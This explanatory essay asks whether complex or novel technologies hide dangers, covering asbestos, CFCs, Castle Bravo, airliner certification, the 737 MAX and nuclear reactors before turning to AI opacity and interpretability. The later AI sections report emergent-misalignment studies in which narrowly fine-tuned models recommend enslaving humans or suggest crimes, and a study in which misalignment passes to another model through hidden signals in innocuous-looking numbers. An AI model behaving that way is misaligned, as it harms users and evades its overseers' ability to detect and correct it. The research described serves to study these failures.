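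In *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, Farman attributed the likely escape more to good fortune than to good judgement, so this case does not prove that people can handle a well-hidden danger once somebody spots it.

### Could an atomic bomb ignite the air?

In 1942, three years before the first atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller suggested at a meeting in Berkeley that such a bomb might ignite the whole atmosphere. Most of the air is nitrogen, and when two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they release energy. If a bomb heated the air enough to make them fuse, that energy might heat the surrounding air enough to do the same, and the reaction might keep spreading.

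A fire spreads only if it produces heat faster than it loses it. Nitrogen nuclei are positively charged and repel one another, so they fuse only at enormous temperatures, when they collide fast enough. Meanwhile, electrons in the hot air give off X-rays, which carry energy away. Hans Bethe, who led the theory division at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, estimated that a runaway reaction was very unlikely.

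Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain the fuller calculation that Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up in 1946. The three divided the rate at which the air would lose energy by the rate at which fusion would produce it, and called the result the safety factor. Above 1, the reaction dies out. The lowest value they found was about 1.6, according to Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*

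The safety margin was as narrow as a factor of 1.6 at about 100 billion degrees, but the air around a bomb reaches only a few million. The physicists had also chosen pessimistic assumptions. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so in one version of the calculation they assumed that any two nuclei that touched would react, whatever their speed. Later measurements showed that fusion was much less likely than that.

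In an essay on the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' website, Bethe gave another argument that didn't depend on the details. The centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million degrees, much hotter than the air around an atomic bomb, yet nuclear reactions there are slow. In cooler air they would be even slower.

This is a good example of people foreseeing a danger that nothing in their experience had prepared them for. But they checked it less thoroughly than the usual story suggests. Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, and Arthur Compton, a physicist he consulted in 1942, had concluded that they needed further experiments to be sure. The first test went ahead in July 1945 without those experiments, and researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured the reaction only in the early 1950s. According to the nuclear history blog Restricted Data, the argument of 1946 also may not be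 exactly the one the physicists relied on before the test.

The 1946 analysis was all about nitrogen, but it left out one of nitrogen's reactions. A bomb releases many neutrons, some of which turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14. By the 1960s, bomb tests had roughly doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere, an increase that archaeologists and other researchers now use in their work.

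### Castle Bravo

An omitted reaction had much worse consequences in Castle Bravo, the test of a new hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954.

A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusing deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Tritium is awkward to store because it decays, so the designers had the bomb make its own from a solid fuel that combined deuterium with lithium. During the explosion, neutrons would split the lithium into helium and tritium, and the tritium would then fuse with the deuterium.

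The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. About 40% was lithium-6, which the designers knew would produce tritium. The rest was lithium-7, which they expected to do almost nothing. But a fast enough neutron also splits lithium-7 into helium and tritium, and releases another neutron. The bomb therefore had far more usable fuel than the designers had expected.

The Castle Bravo bomb exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT (15 megatons), two to three times what its designers expected. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives the predicted yield as 5 to 6 megatons, while Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives it as 6 to 7. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Restricted Data (2013) calls the test the greatest single radiological disaster in American history.

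Nobody had examined the danger, although physicists could have measured what fast neutrons do to lithium-7. Oak Ridge was measuring other nuclear reactions in those years. The designers were wrong about one of the fuel's three main ingredients. They did not have trillions of combinations to check, as the designers of a large machine might.

The same laboratory was more cautious in the ignition calculation. Its physicists didn't know how nitrogen would behave, so they assumed the worst, whereas the designers assumed that lithium-7 would do nothing.

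### Does delay grow with complexity?

| Case | First use and first credible warning | From warning to remedy | How people missed the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | Mined from 1879, warning in 1898 | 33 years to weak rules, about 100 to a ban | Lung scarring ignored; cancers not foreseen in 1898, but ignored after about 1964 |
| Leaded petrol | Produced from about 1923, warning in 1922 | About 50 to 60 years | Mostly ignored; harm from low doses unexamined |
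| CFCs | Sold from about 1930, warning in 1974 | 4 years to the US aerosol ban, 13 to a treaty | Close to unknowable at first, perhaps unexamined by 1970 |
| Igniting the atmosphere | First bomb in 1945, warning in 1942 | Calculated before the test, measured after it | Not missed |
| Castle Bravo | Tested in 1954, designers did not expect the extra reaction | Nine years to a treaty against tests in the atmosphere | Unexamined |

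The delays between warning and action count against the idea that complexity hides danger. Governments took a century to ban asbestos, which is a rock, but only 13 years to agree a treaty on CFCs, even though the case against CFCs depended on the chemistry of the upper atmosphere. Money explains more of the difference than complexity does. Asbestos was cheap because its price left out the cost of the illness it caused, and industry cartels held back substitutes. Ethanol could have replaced lead in petrol, but it was likely to be much less profitable.

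However, the time from warning to remedy shows how long people ignored a danger, while the hidden-danger claim is about how long they took to notice it. Ranking the cases by time to notice changes their order. People warned about lead and atmospheric ignition before anyone used the technology. The danger of asbestos took 19 years to notice, and that of CFCs took more than 40. The Bravo designers learned of the danger from the explosion.

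CFCs and Bravo therefore give the claim some support, since in both cases the danger came from an interaction that people had overlooked. But neither case shows that complex technologies are the problem. A CFC molecule has only a handful of atoms. The atmosphere it enters is complicated, as is the human body, which DES entered. More plausibly, a simple product can have a well-hidden danger when it enters a complex system that people barely understand.

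Five cases cannot establish a trend, and these five aren't independent, since two came from Midgley's work and another two from Los Alamos. The slowest responses were also in the earliest cases, when few countries had agencies to protect workers or the environment, so the CFC treaty may have come quickly because the problem arose late in the century.

Any list of historical cases is also biased because it can include only dangers that somebody has discovered. Dangers that remain hidden are missing, and they would be the strongest evidence for the hidden-danger claim. Most dangers that engineers noticed and fixed during routine work are missing too, which biases the list in the other direction.

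### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The histories of asbestos and leaded petrol told here come from two reports by the European Environment Agency, a body of the European Union. The 2001 report contained 14 case studies of hazards for which there had been early warnings but no preventive action. *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) added more case studies and found that in nine further cases there had been more than enough evidence to act much earlier. It also blamed businesses for being slow and sometimes obstructive.

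This is good evidence that people ignore warnings, but it cannot show how often, because the editors looked for such cases. If a hundred people warn of a hundred dangers and one proves right, a history of that one warning will make everyone who ignored it look foolish. Knowing how many other warnings the officials of 1898 or 1925 were receiving, and how many were wrong, would help us judge whether to blame them.

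The agency recognised the gap. While preparing the first report, its editors had invited industry representatives to submit examples of precautions that turned out to be unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) then searched the literature, interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They concluded that only four of these were false alarms.

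Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, set out the definition for the 2013 report. A case had to meet two conditions:

- A regulator suspected a risk and took measures to reduce it.
- Later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence", that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. They took this term from a scale on which it means 67% to 95%.

They judged about a third of the 88 cases to be real risks, including acid rain. They considered the evidence for another third still unsettled, including the evidence on mobile phones and brain cancer. They excluded most of the others because no regulator had acted, because the critics had considered only one of several risks, or because the dispute was about weighing one risk against another.

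The remaining four were American. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned, but it did not. In 1977 the authorities required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which they wrongly believed caused cancer in people. The Food and Drug Administration was reluctant to let food be irradiated to kill germs. And in 1976 the government set out to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu.

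The warning behind the flu programme was credible. Twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill and one died. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and as far as the experts knew, no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the signs were clearer, but the committee never openly discussed this. The government vaccinated 40 million people, and the epidemic never came. Some people died as a result of the programme. An official comparing this warning with Deane's at the time could easily have judged the flu warning stronger.

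Cox (2007), one of several critics of the count, argues in *Regulatory False Positives* that the reviewers labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real". For example, he says they treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and alleged statistical associations as proven causes. By such criteria, he says, even a nonexistent risk could pass as real, which might explain why they found so few false alarms.

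In his review of the first report, Maynard made the more basic point that when a regulator stops something early, nobody may ever learn whether it would have done harm. Companies probably abandon some good drugs after a worrying laboratory test, and those drugs don't appear on any list of mistakes. The Scientific Alliance, a group critical of precautionary regulation, complained on the Cambridge Network site that the definition leaves out any scare that did not lead to regulation. The best-known example is the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism. It discouraged parents from vaccinating their children, but it did not count because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine.

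Hansen and Tickner have a fair answer to part of this. Most of their 88 cases came from a few works that claimed to have found false alarms, so they were testing examples chosen by critics of regulation. If a third of those were real risks, the critics had been careless. But this also means that 4 in 88 is the share of alleged false alarms that a strict test confirmed, not the error rate of warnings, and the unsettled cases may still raise it. The count doesn't fully support their conclusion that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

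The definition also suits their question, whether precaution leads to needless regulation, better than the question here, which is how well people can foresee danger. Answering that means counting every wrong warning, whether or not a regulator acted on it, including the scares over MMR and over coffee and pancreatic cancer.

A better method is to collect the warnings first and judge them afterwards. The American researcher Allan Mazur came closer to this when he judged 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s with 30 to 50 years of hindsight. Their subjects included fluoridated water, the pesticide DDT, nuclear tests and birth control pills. According to a research grant summary, he planned to re-examine an existing collection of over 40 case studies of public warnings from 1947 to 1973. Using an existing collection reduces the temptation to pick only the warnings that came true, though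 a warning still had to attract public attention to be included.

Mazur looked at who first raised each alarm, what biases its main backers had and how the media covered it. He found that some features visible at the start of a controversy help separate true warnings from false ones. If he is right, officials could have made better use of the warnings even without understanding the science any better. But with only 31 warnings, it would be hard to tell whether those about complicated technologies were less reliable than the rest.

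## Why have some complex machines become safer?

Airliners are the strongest counterexample to the idea that complexity hides danger. They have become much more complicated since the 1960s, especially in their automated systems, yet flying has become much safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compared passenger deaths from accidents and attacks with the number of passengers boarding commercial flights. MIT News, in *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, gives the results of their peer-reviewed paper:

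| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of 39. More recent figures vary more from year to year. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, counted 387 deaths in 2025, or 78 per billion passengers, up from 65 per billion the year before, even though the number of fatal accidents fell from ten to four. One crash killed 260 people. Accidents are now so rare that a single crash can dominate a year's figures, so averages over several years are more informative. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, found one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one for every 3.5 million in 2012–2016.

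This record alone doesn't show whether complexity hides dangers, because a machine can crash less often while its remaining faults become harder to find. But regulators also estimated how reliable airliners would be before any passengers boarded, and most of those estimates proved accurate. If complexity made dangers impossible to foresee, the estimates should have been wrong.

### A billion hours without a failure

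In *The Aviation Paradox* (2017), the sociologist John Downer argues that nobody should be able to make such predictions. Before approving a new airliner design to carry passengers, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires every safety-critical system to average more than a billion flight hours between failures. To show this, a test would have to run for over 114,000 years without a failure, or 114 years with a thousand copies tested at once.

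Engineers get round this with redundancy, meaning spare parts that take over when others fail. If a part has a 0.0001 chance of failing over a given period, the chance that it and an identical backup both fail is 0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001, or one in 100 million. Engineers need to test only for the 0.0001 failure rate of a single part, which is feasible.

As with Challenger's seals, the multiplication is valid only if the two parts fail independently. Birds fly in flocks, so a plane that has a bird in one engine is more likely to have one in the other. An engine can also explode and damage the rest of the aircraft.

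The tests of individual parts are uncertain too. To check that an engine can survive a bird strike, engineers run it at full power and fire dead birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture. Experts disagree about which birds to use, how many, and how fast to fire them. No test reproduces everything about a real flight, and nobody can be certain that the omissions don't matter. A rough match is good enough for most products, but a claim about a billion hours of flight can be wrong because the test left out a condition that arises once in a hundred million hours.

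### What the tests missed on Aloha 243

On 28 April 1988, Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737, was flying at 24,000 feet between two Hawaiian islands when an 18-foot strip of its fuselage tore off. First-class passengers sat strapped into their seats in the open air. A flight attendant died and 65 people were injured, but the pilots landed the plane.

Downer (2010) explains in *Anatomy of a Disaster* why this surprised engineers. Boeing had expected the aluminium skin to crack eventually, so it divided the skin into ten-inch panels bordered by straps that would redirect a tear. A small flap would then open and let the air out safely. The design allowed for tears of up to 40 inches. Boeing thought the worst damage would come from a broken engine blade, so it drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section, and the skin flapped open as planned. To test for wear, Boeing pressurised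 and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number expected in the aircraft's working life, and no major cracks appeared.

However, the test fuselage was new, properly glued and in a dry laboratory. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old, had faulty glue between its metal sheets and flew in warm, salty air. Salt water got between the sheets, corroded the metal and put stress on the rivets. Tiny cracks grew around a row of rivet holes, then suddenly joined into one crack longer than 40 inches, which the straps could not contain.

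Downer calls this an epistemic accident, meaning an accident caused by a technical assumption that was wrong even though people had good reasons to believe it. Perrow's normal accidents need several small failures to combine, but an epistemic accident can come from a single mistaken belief about a material. It is also likely to happen again until someone finds the mistake. In 1954 a De Havilland Comet airliner broke up over the sea, and investigators could not work out why. A second Comet crashed from the same cause within months. Investigators then recovered the wreckage and found that the square windows concentrated stress at their corners.

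Downer considers the Aloha accident unforeseeable, which seems a little generous. By his own account, the industry already knew that some early 737s had flaws that made their skin crack. US investigators also blamed Aloha's maintenance, although the airline disputed this. Engineers could arguably have discovered the danger by putting a badly glued panel in salt water and testing it for fatigue, but it would have been hard to pick out that test in advance from all the others they might have run.

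Downer's concept suggests that novelty may hide danger more than complexity does. A panel made of a new composite material has few interacting parts, but engineers know less about how it ages than about how aluminium ages. People may partly blame complexity because new machines are often complex too. DES and CFCs also fit this explanation, since they were simple chemicals but new.

### Why airliners are safe anyway

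Downer argues that regulators look at how earlier aircraft have performed, check that the changes won't make things worse, and assume that the new aircraft will be about as reliable as the old ones. In his account, they do not really predict reliability from tests and calculations, even though their paperwork suggests that they do.

Airliners have become safer because airlines fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft, often for 20 hours a day, so even very rare faults show up. Investigators try to find out what went wrong, sometimes searching the ocean floor for years, and manufacturers correct their designs. Manufacturers also change designs slowly, so what they learned from old aircraft still applies to new ones. They expected composite materials and computerised flight controls to save weight and fuel, but waited to adopt them until military aircraft had used them for decades.

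Design stability is hard to define, though. An industry that has adopted composite structures and computerised controls doesn't look especially stable, and Downer acknowledges research in which many aviation engineers called the move to composites radical. If people judge how stable a design was only after seeing its safety record, the explanation becomes circular, as Perrow feared his own might be. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) instead credits safety cases for helping the industry cope with composites. Developers write a documented argument that the system is safe, and independent reviewers check it.

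Much of the fall in deaths also has little to do with parts breaking less often. Barnett points to pilot training, the work of safety agencies, and technology such as collision-avoidance systems. Collision-avoidance systems make aircraft both more complex and safer. In 2018–2022, passengers were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding in the countries with the worst safety records as in those with the best. Airlines around the world buy from the same few large manufacturers, so training, maintenance and oversight probably explain a good part of that gap.

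Accident investigation is also less consistent than its reputation suggests. IATA found that governments had completed only 63% of reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023 in line with their international obligations, and only 19% in Africa. Aviation may stay safe despite these gaps because a lesson from one crash can protect passengers on similar aircraft worldwide.

### Concorde and nuclear reactors

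Concorde, the supersonic airliner that entered service in 1976, met none of Downer's conditions well. It cruised at 1,354 miles per hour, more than twice the speed of today's airliners. Flying that fast required a new wing shape, heat-resistant alloys, unusual landing gear and a nose that moved so the pilots could see the runway. Its engines shared housings, which regulations forbid on other airliners.

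Only 14 Concordes entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights before retiring in 2003. The Boeing 737 made over a thousand times as many in the same period. One Concorde crashed, near Paris in July 2000, and its shared engine housings contributed to the crash. One crash in 50,000 flights is a very poor record for an airliner, though people often remember Concorde as safe because it crashed only once.

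Concorde crashed only once, which could have been bad luck. If its true risk had been one crash per million flights, it would have had about a 5% chance of crashing at least once in 50,000 flights. It was therefore probably less safe than ordinary airliners, but nobody can say by how much. So few flights would also have made it hard for engineers to find its remaining faults.

Nuclear reactors have a similar problem. The world had about 400 of them in 2011. Downer calculates that even if all had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, they would have accumulated only about a tenth of the hours needed to demonstrate the reliability regulators require. Reactors also differ from one another much more than airliners do. Some use water for cooling and others use gas, each type has several generations, and builders adapt individual plants to local earthquake and flood risks.

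Reactors have operated long enough to show that they are less safe than promised. Downer cites one estimate of a serious meltdown every 3,000 reactor-years, or one every seven or eight years for 400 reactors. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts said that accidents in those designs revealed little about plants elsewhere. Downer answers that if accidents at different plants are irrelevant, so are those plants' years without accidents.

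At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami overwhelmed the plant's flood defences. In *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, Downer (2019) argues that the plant's designers relied on the best estimates of earthquake size available at the time. Regulators checked the defences against the same estimates, so their checks could not reveal that the estimates were wrong. But he concedes that the science had arguably moved on by 2011. If so, the limits of the science hid the danger at first, and people later ignored it.

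### The 737 MAX, a big change treated as a small one

The Boeing 737 MAX was the twelfth variation on a design that the FAA first approved in 1967. It had larger engines in a different position, which affected its stability in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. According to Fortune (2020), Boeing wanted the MAX to feel exactly like the previous generation of 737s to pilots.

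The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle at which it met the air, but MCAS used readings from only one. The *Final Committee Report* by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes two crashes that killed 346 people after that sensor failed. On 29 October 2018, MCAS pushed down the nose of a Lion Air flight more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea. The same problem brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019.

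MCAS had also misfired on the Lion Air aircraft the day before its crash. A third pilot happened to be in the cockpit and told the crew which switches would stop it, much as a newcomer recognised the open valve at Three Mile Island. The captain logged the warnings from that flight but not the use of the switches, so the next crew did not know that the switches had worked.

After the crashes, the FAA commissioned a review by aviation specialists from nine countries and the European Union. US rules let a manufacturer that modifies an approved design reassess only the parts it has changed and any others the change affects. The resulting report, JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this process, but that it did not adequately cover the combined effects of many changes. Boeing first designed MCAS as a fairly mild system for certain high-speed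 turns, then modified it into a much more aggressive one that also acted at low speeds.

These findings support the claim that complexity hides danger, since JATR warns that the whole aircraft becomes much harder to check as its systems become more complex. But Boeing had evidence of this particular danger. Fortune reports that in 2012 a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and concluded that the result could be catastrophic. The House investigators also accused Boeing of hiding the existence of MCAS from pilots, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020).

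In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer also attributes the MAX crashes to avoidable design flaws. He points out that regulators can never fully define what counts as a light modification, so design stability depends partly on the manufacturer's judgement and honesty. Boeing was under heavy pressure to compete with a new Airbus.

### Do AI systems meet the same conditions?

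Downer's evidence comes mainly from aircraft and reactors, so applying his conditions to AI is an inference. AI does well on one condition, the amount of experience, because developers can run millions of identical copies of a model. A million copies running around the clock would accumulate a billion hours in about six weeks.

But those hours are useful only if people notice the failures. A plane crash is obvious, but people may never discover that an AI gave bad medical advice in a private chat. Identical copies of an AI also share the same weaknesses, so using one to check another provides poor redundancy. Their errors are unlikely to be independent, so multiplying their individual error rates would probably underestimate the chance that both are wrong.

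AI does worst on design stability. Developers replace leading models within months, and people give the new models tasks that no earlier version could do. Even an unchanged product can become less predictable when people use it differently. Downer mentions the US infantry's rifles, whose reliability data became much less useful in Vietnam, where the air was humid and discipline had changed. The 737 MAX is a warning against assuming that a new version needs little checking because it shares a name with the old one.

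Unlike aircraft makers, AI developers can save the requests that caused an old model to fail and quickly try them all on its replacement. This shows whether the new model repeats those failures, but not how it will fail at tasks that nobody gave the old one.

Several authors think AI should borrow aviation's methods for learning from failure. *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers* (Macrae, 2023) looks to air crash investigation for lessons in governing AI safety. *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses Chatzipanagiotis's proposal to set up independent investigators for AI incidents and to separate reporting from legal liability, which should make people more willing to report mistakes. It also cautions that aviation is only a partial guide. These measures would improve investigation, but they would not make the findings apply to the next AI model. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* notes that developers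 and reviewers are already struggling to adapt safety cases to AI quickly enough.

Aviation has been cautious about AI. *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos* (Hayes and Skogstad, 2025) reports that the industry allows AI only in tasks unrelated to safety and bans machine learning, the method behind today's AI models, from in-flight operations. The paper adds that these restrictions severely limit the possible benefits and that regulators plan to allow more uses of AI.

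## Is AI harder to understand than earlier machines?

An engineer can say what each part of an airliner is for, because somebody designed it for a purpose and documented it. Nobody can do this for an AI model. Its developers choose the general layout and the training examples, but its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody chose.

### How training makes a model opaque

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns the text so far into lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the results and passes on an output. The model then gives every possible next token a probability.

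The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. Training improves them by repeating three steps:

1. The model predicts the next token in a piece of real text.
2. The training program measures the error, or loss. The usual formula is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If p was 25%, the loss is 1.39, and if p was 50%, the loss is 0.69.
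3. For each weight, the program calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it.

Somebody at Boeing can look up why a rivet has a certain diameter, but a weight in an AI model has the value 0.0173 only because that value, together with all the others, reduced the model's error during training. Emmanuel Ameisen, a researcher at Anthropic, calls models "almost grown" in O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World*. He compares studying them to studying a mouse, because in both cases researchers switch off a part and see what changes.

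The operators at Three Mile Island had no gauge that directly showed the water level in the reactor core. AI developers, by contrast, can read every number in their model exactly, but they can't explain what the numbers do together.

Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* points out that people also used steam engines for a long time without knowing the underlying physics. The comparison is only half right, because the builder of a steam engine could still explain what a part such as the piston was for, which AI developers often can't do for the parts of their models.

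### Which abilities will appear?

It may be hard to predict which abilities a new model will have, how it will behave in new situations, and what people will do with it.

A language model's average loss is fairly easy to predict. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls along a smooth curve as models grow. Given enough data, it is proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of weights, so a model with ten times as many weights has about 16% less loss. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from much smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

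But nobody can tell from a 16% lower loss whether the model can now find the bug in a program. OpenAI could predict GPT-4's success on some programming problems, but reported that other abilities remained hard to predict.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) lists tasks, including arithmetic, on which small models did little better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. It defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger ones have, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

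Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and the test gives credit only if all ten digits are right. If the model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it passes with probability p¹⁰:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
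|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

If a model gets steadily better at predicting each digit of an answer, its progress can look like a sudden leap when only fully correct answers are counted. On one large collection of tests, Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods.

As of 2026, both views seem right. Models' underlying progress is often smooth, but an ability can still seem to appear suddenly because people care about whether the whole answer is right, and one wrong digit makes a sum wrong. It is also easier to find a score that makes progress look smooth after an ability has appeared than before.

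Developers sometimes don't know what an existing model can do. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima and colleagues added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic word problems. On one set of problems, this raised an OpenAI model's score from 17.7% to 78.7% without any change to its weights. What a model can do therefore depends partly on how people use it. Earlier technologies also had unexpected uses. Manufacturers found over 100 uses for asbestos within 20 years, but not by rewording a request.

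### Narrow training, broad effects

According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), the best evidence that models can behave unpredictably in new situations comes from a discovery that Betley and colleagues made by accident and reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a small set of examples. The set contained 6,000 requests for programming help, each with a reply whose code had a security flaw that the reply did not mention.

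The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight questions on other subjects. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for example recommending that AI enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. Training on those examples did not make the model misaligned on other subjects, so insecure code alone can't explain the effect.

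In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced the same effect with wrong advice on eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested crimes to a user who needed money quickly. Training on correct advice did not cause this. Subtle errors had slightly more effect than glaring ones, which makes the problem harder to catch by skimming the training data.

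Wang and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the model. They used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the model's internal activity into 2.1 million patterns. They picked out 1,000 that had become more active after the bad training and strengthened each one in turn. Ten patterns had especially strong control over the misalignment, above all one they called the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

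In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar patterns in four other models and traced them to web documents about villains and domination. On this account, a model learns from ordinary text to imitate villains, and the narrow training makes it do so more often.

Later experiments make the effect look much less uniform. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight openly available models on each of 13 datasets. They then measured eight kinds of bad behaviour with 3,202 test items, leaving out items on the subject of the training. Their score is the increase in bad behaviour as a share of the largest possible increase:

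(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If the rate rises from 20% to 60%, the score is 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. The models' average scores ranged from 0.565 down to 0.001, with no clear relationship to size. The worst model also lost nearly 7 percentage points on ordinary ability tests, so some of its bad answers may reflect incompetence. The best model may have scored so low because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture unchanged.

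When Domingues and colleagues asked the models trained on insecure code the original eight questions, the average rate of misaligned answers was 0.00. They found almost none of the misalignment seen in GPT-4o on those questions, although the same training did make the models' answers more discriminatory. They say the cause of emergent misalignment is still contested.

*Persona Features* also reported that just 200 good examples were enough to fully suppress the misalignment that insecure code had caused. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with such results. A few good examples also seemed to repair its models almost at once, but this depended largely on the length of the responses. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

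An effect that depends on such details is less alarming than a universal one, but harder to predict. However, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on the test questions, measured before the narrow training, could be used to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. If that holds for other models, developers could look for this danger in advance.

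*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a case that is harder to inspect. The researchers made a model misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it write sequences of numbers. They threw out any sequence containing one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned, even though someone reading them would have seen only harmless numbers.

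### No complete list of failures

Nuclear engineers assess risk by breaking a catastrophe into smaller events. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of this approach. Its engineers listed the ways in which parts of a reactor could fail, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities. The method works only if people can name most of the failures in advance.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, explain why AI fits this method poorly. They drew on a workshop with 22 experts and on their own later analysis, and named three features that distinguish AI from traditional safety-critical industries:

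- AI systems have such open-ended abilities that nobody can list all the ways they might fail.
- Steady technical improvement can suddenly change how likely a harm is.
- The outcome depends heavily on human behaviour and on where people use the system.

The last feature does little to distinguish AI from earlier machines, since what happened in the reactor at Three Mile Island also depended on what its operators believed. Jackson and colleagues also overstate how predictable older industries are when they write that failures there can be clearly specified and bounded. Boeing had specified how the skin of a 737 would tear, but the skin of the 737 flying as Aloha Airlines Flight 243 tore in a different way.

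AI differs from earlier machines in that its abilities are open-ended. An airliner has one main job, and people can recognise most failures to do it. The same language model may write a contract and control a computer, and its errors can be hard to notice, since a wrong legal clause may read just as well as a correct one.

Jackson and colleagues want AI risk assessors to combine test results, incident records and expert estimates, and to keep updating them. But they note that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified. This is the same mistake as assuming that Challenger's two seals would fail independently.

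### What can researchers read inside a model?

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model. For years its main obstacle was that single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. A well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks arbitrarily pack concepts together in the same neurons, and that people would have to separate those concepts before understanding anything.

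Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, in October 2026, that the older view, which he had helped to spread, was largely a misreading. He now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. He thinks the neuron detects a pointed shape that cat faces and car fronts share, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. From preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, counting each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately.

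A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable in 2023. The blogger thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* that this figure is not directly comparable with the later 90%. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer comparison. The 2023 figure came from the model GPT-2 XL, and when Cammarata re-examined that model with newer tools, he judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. A looser standard may explain some of that increase, but probably not all of it.

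Other evidence supports this. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also used the descriptions to simulate switched-off neurons. At high levels of activity, the simulations repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

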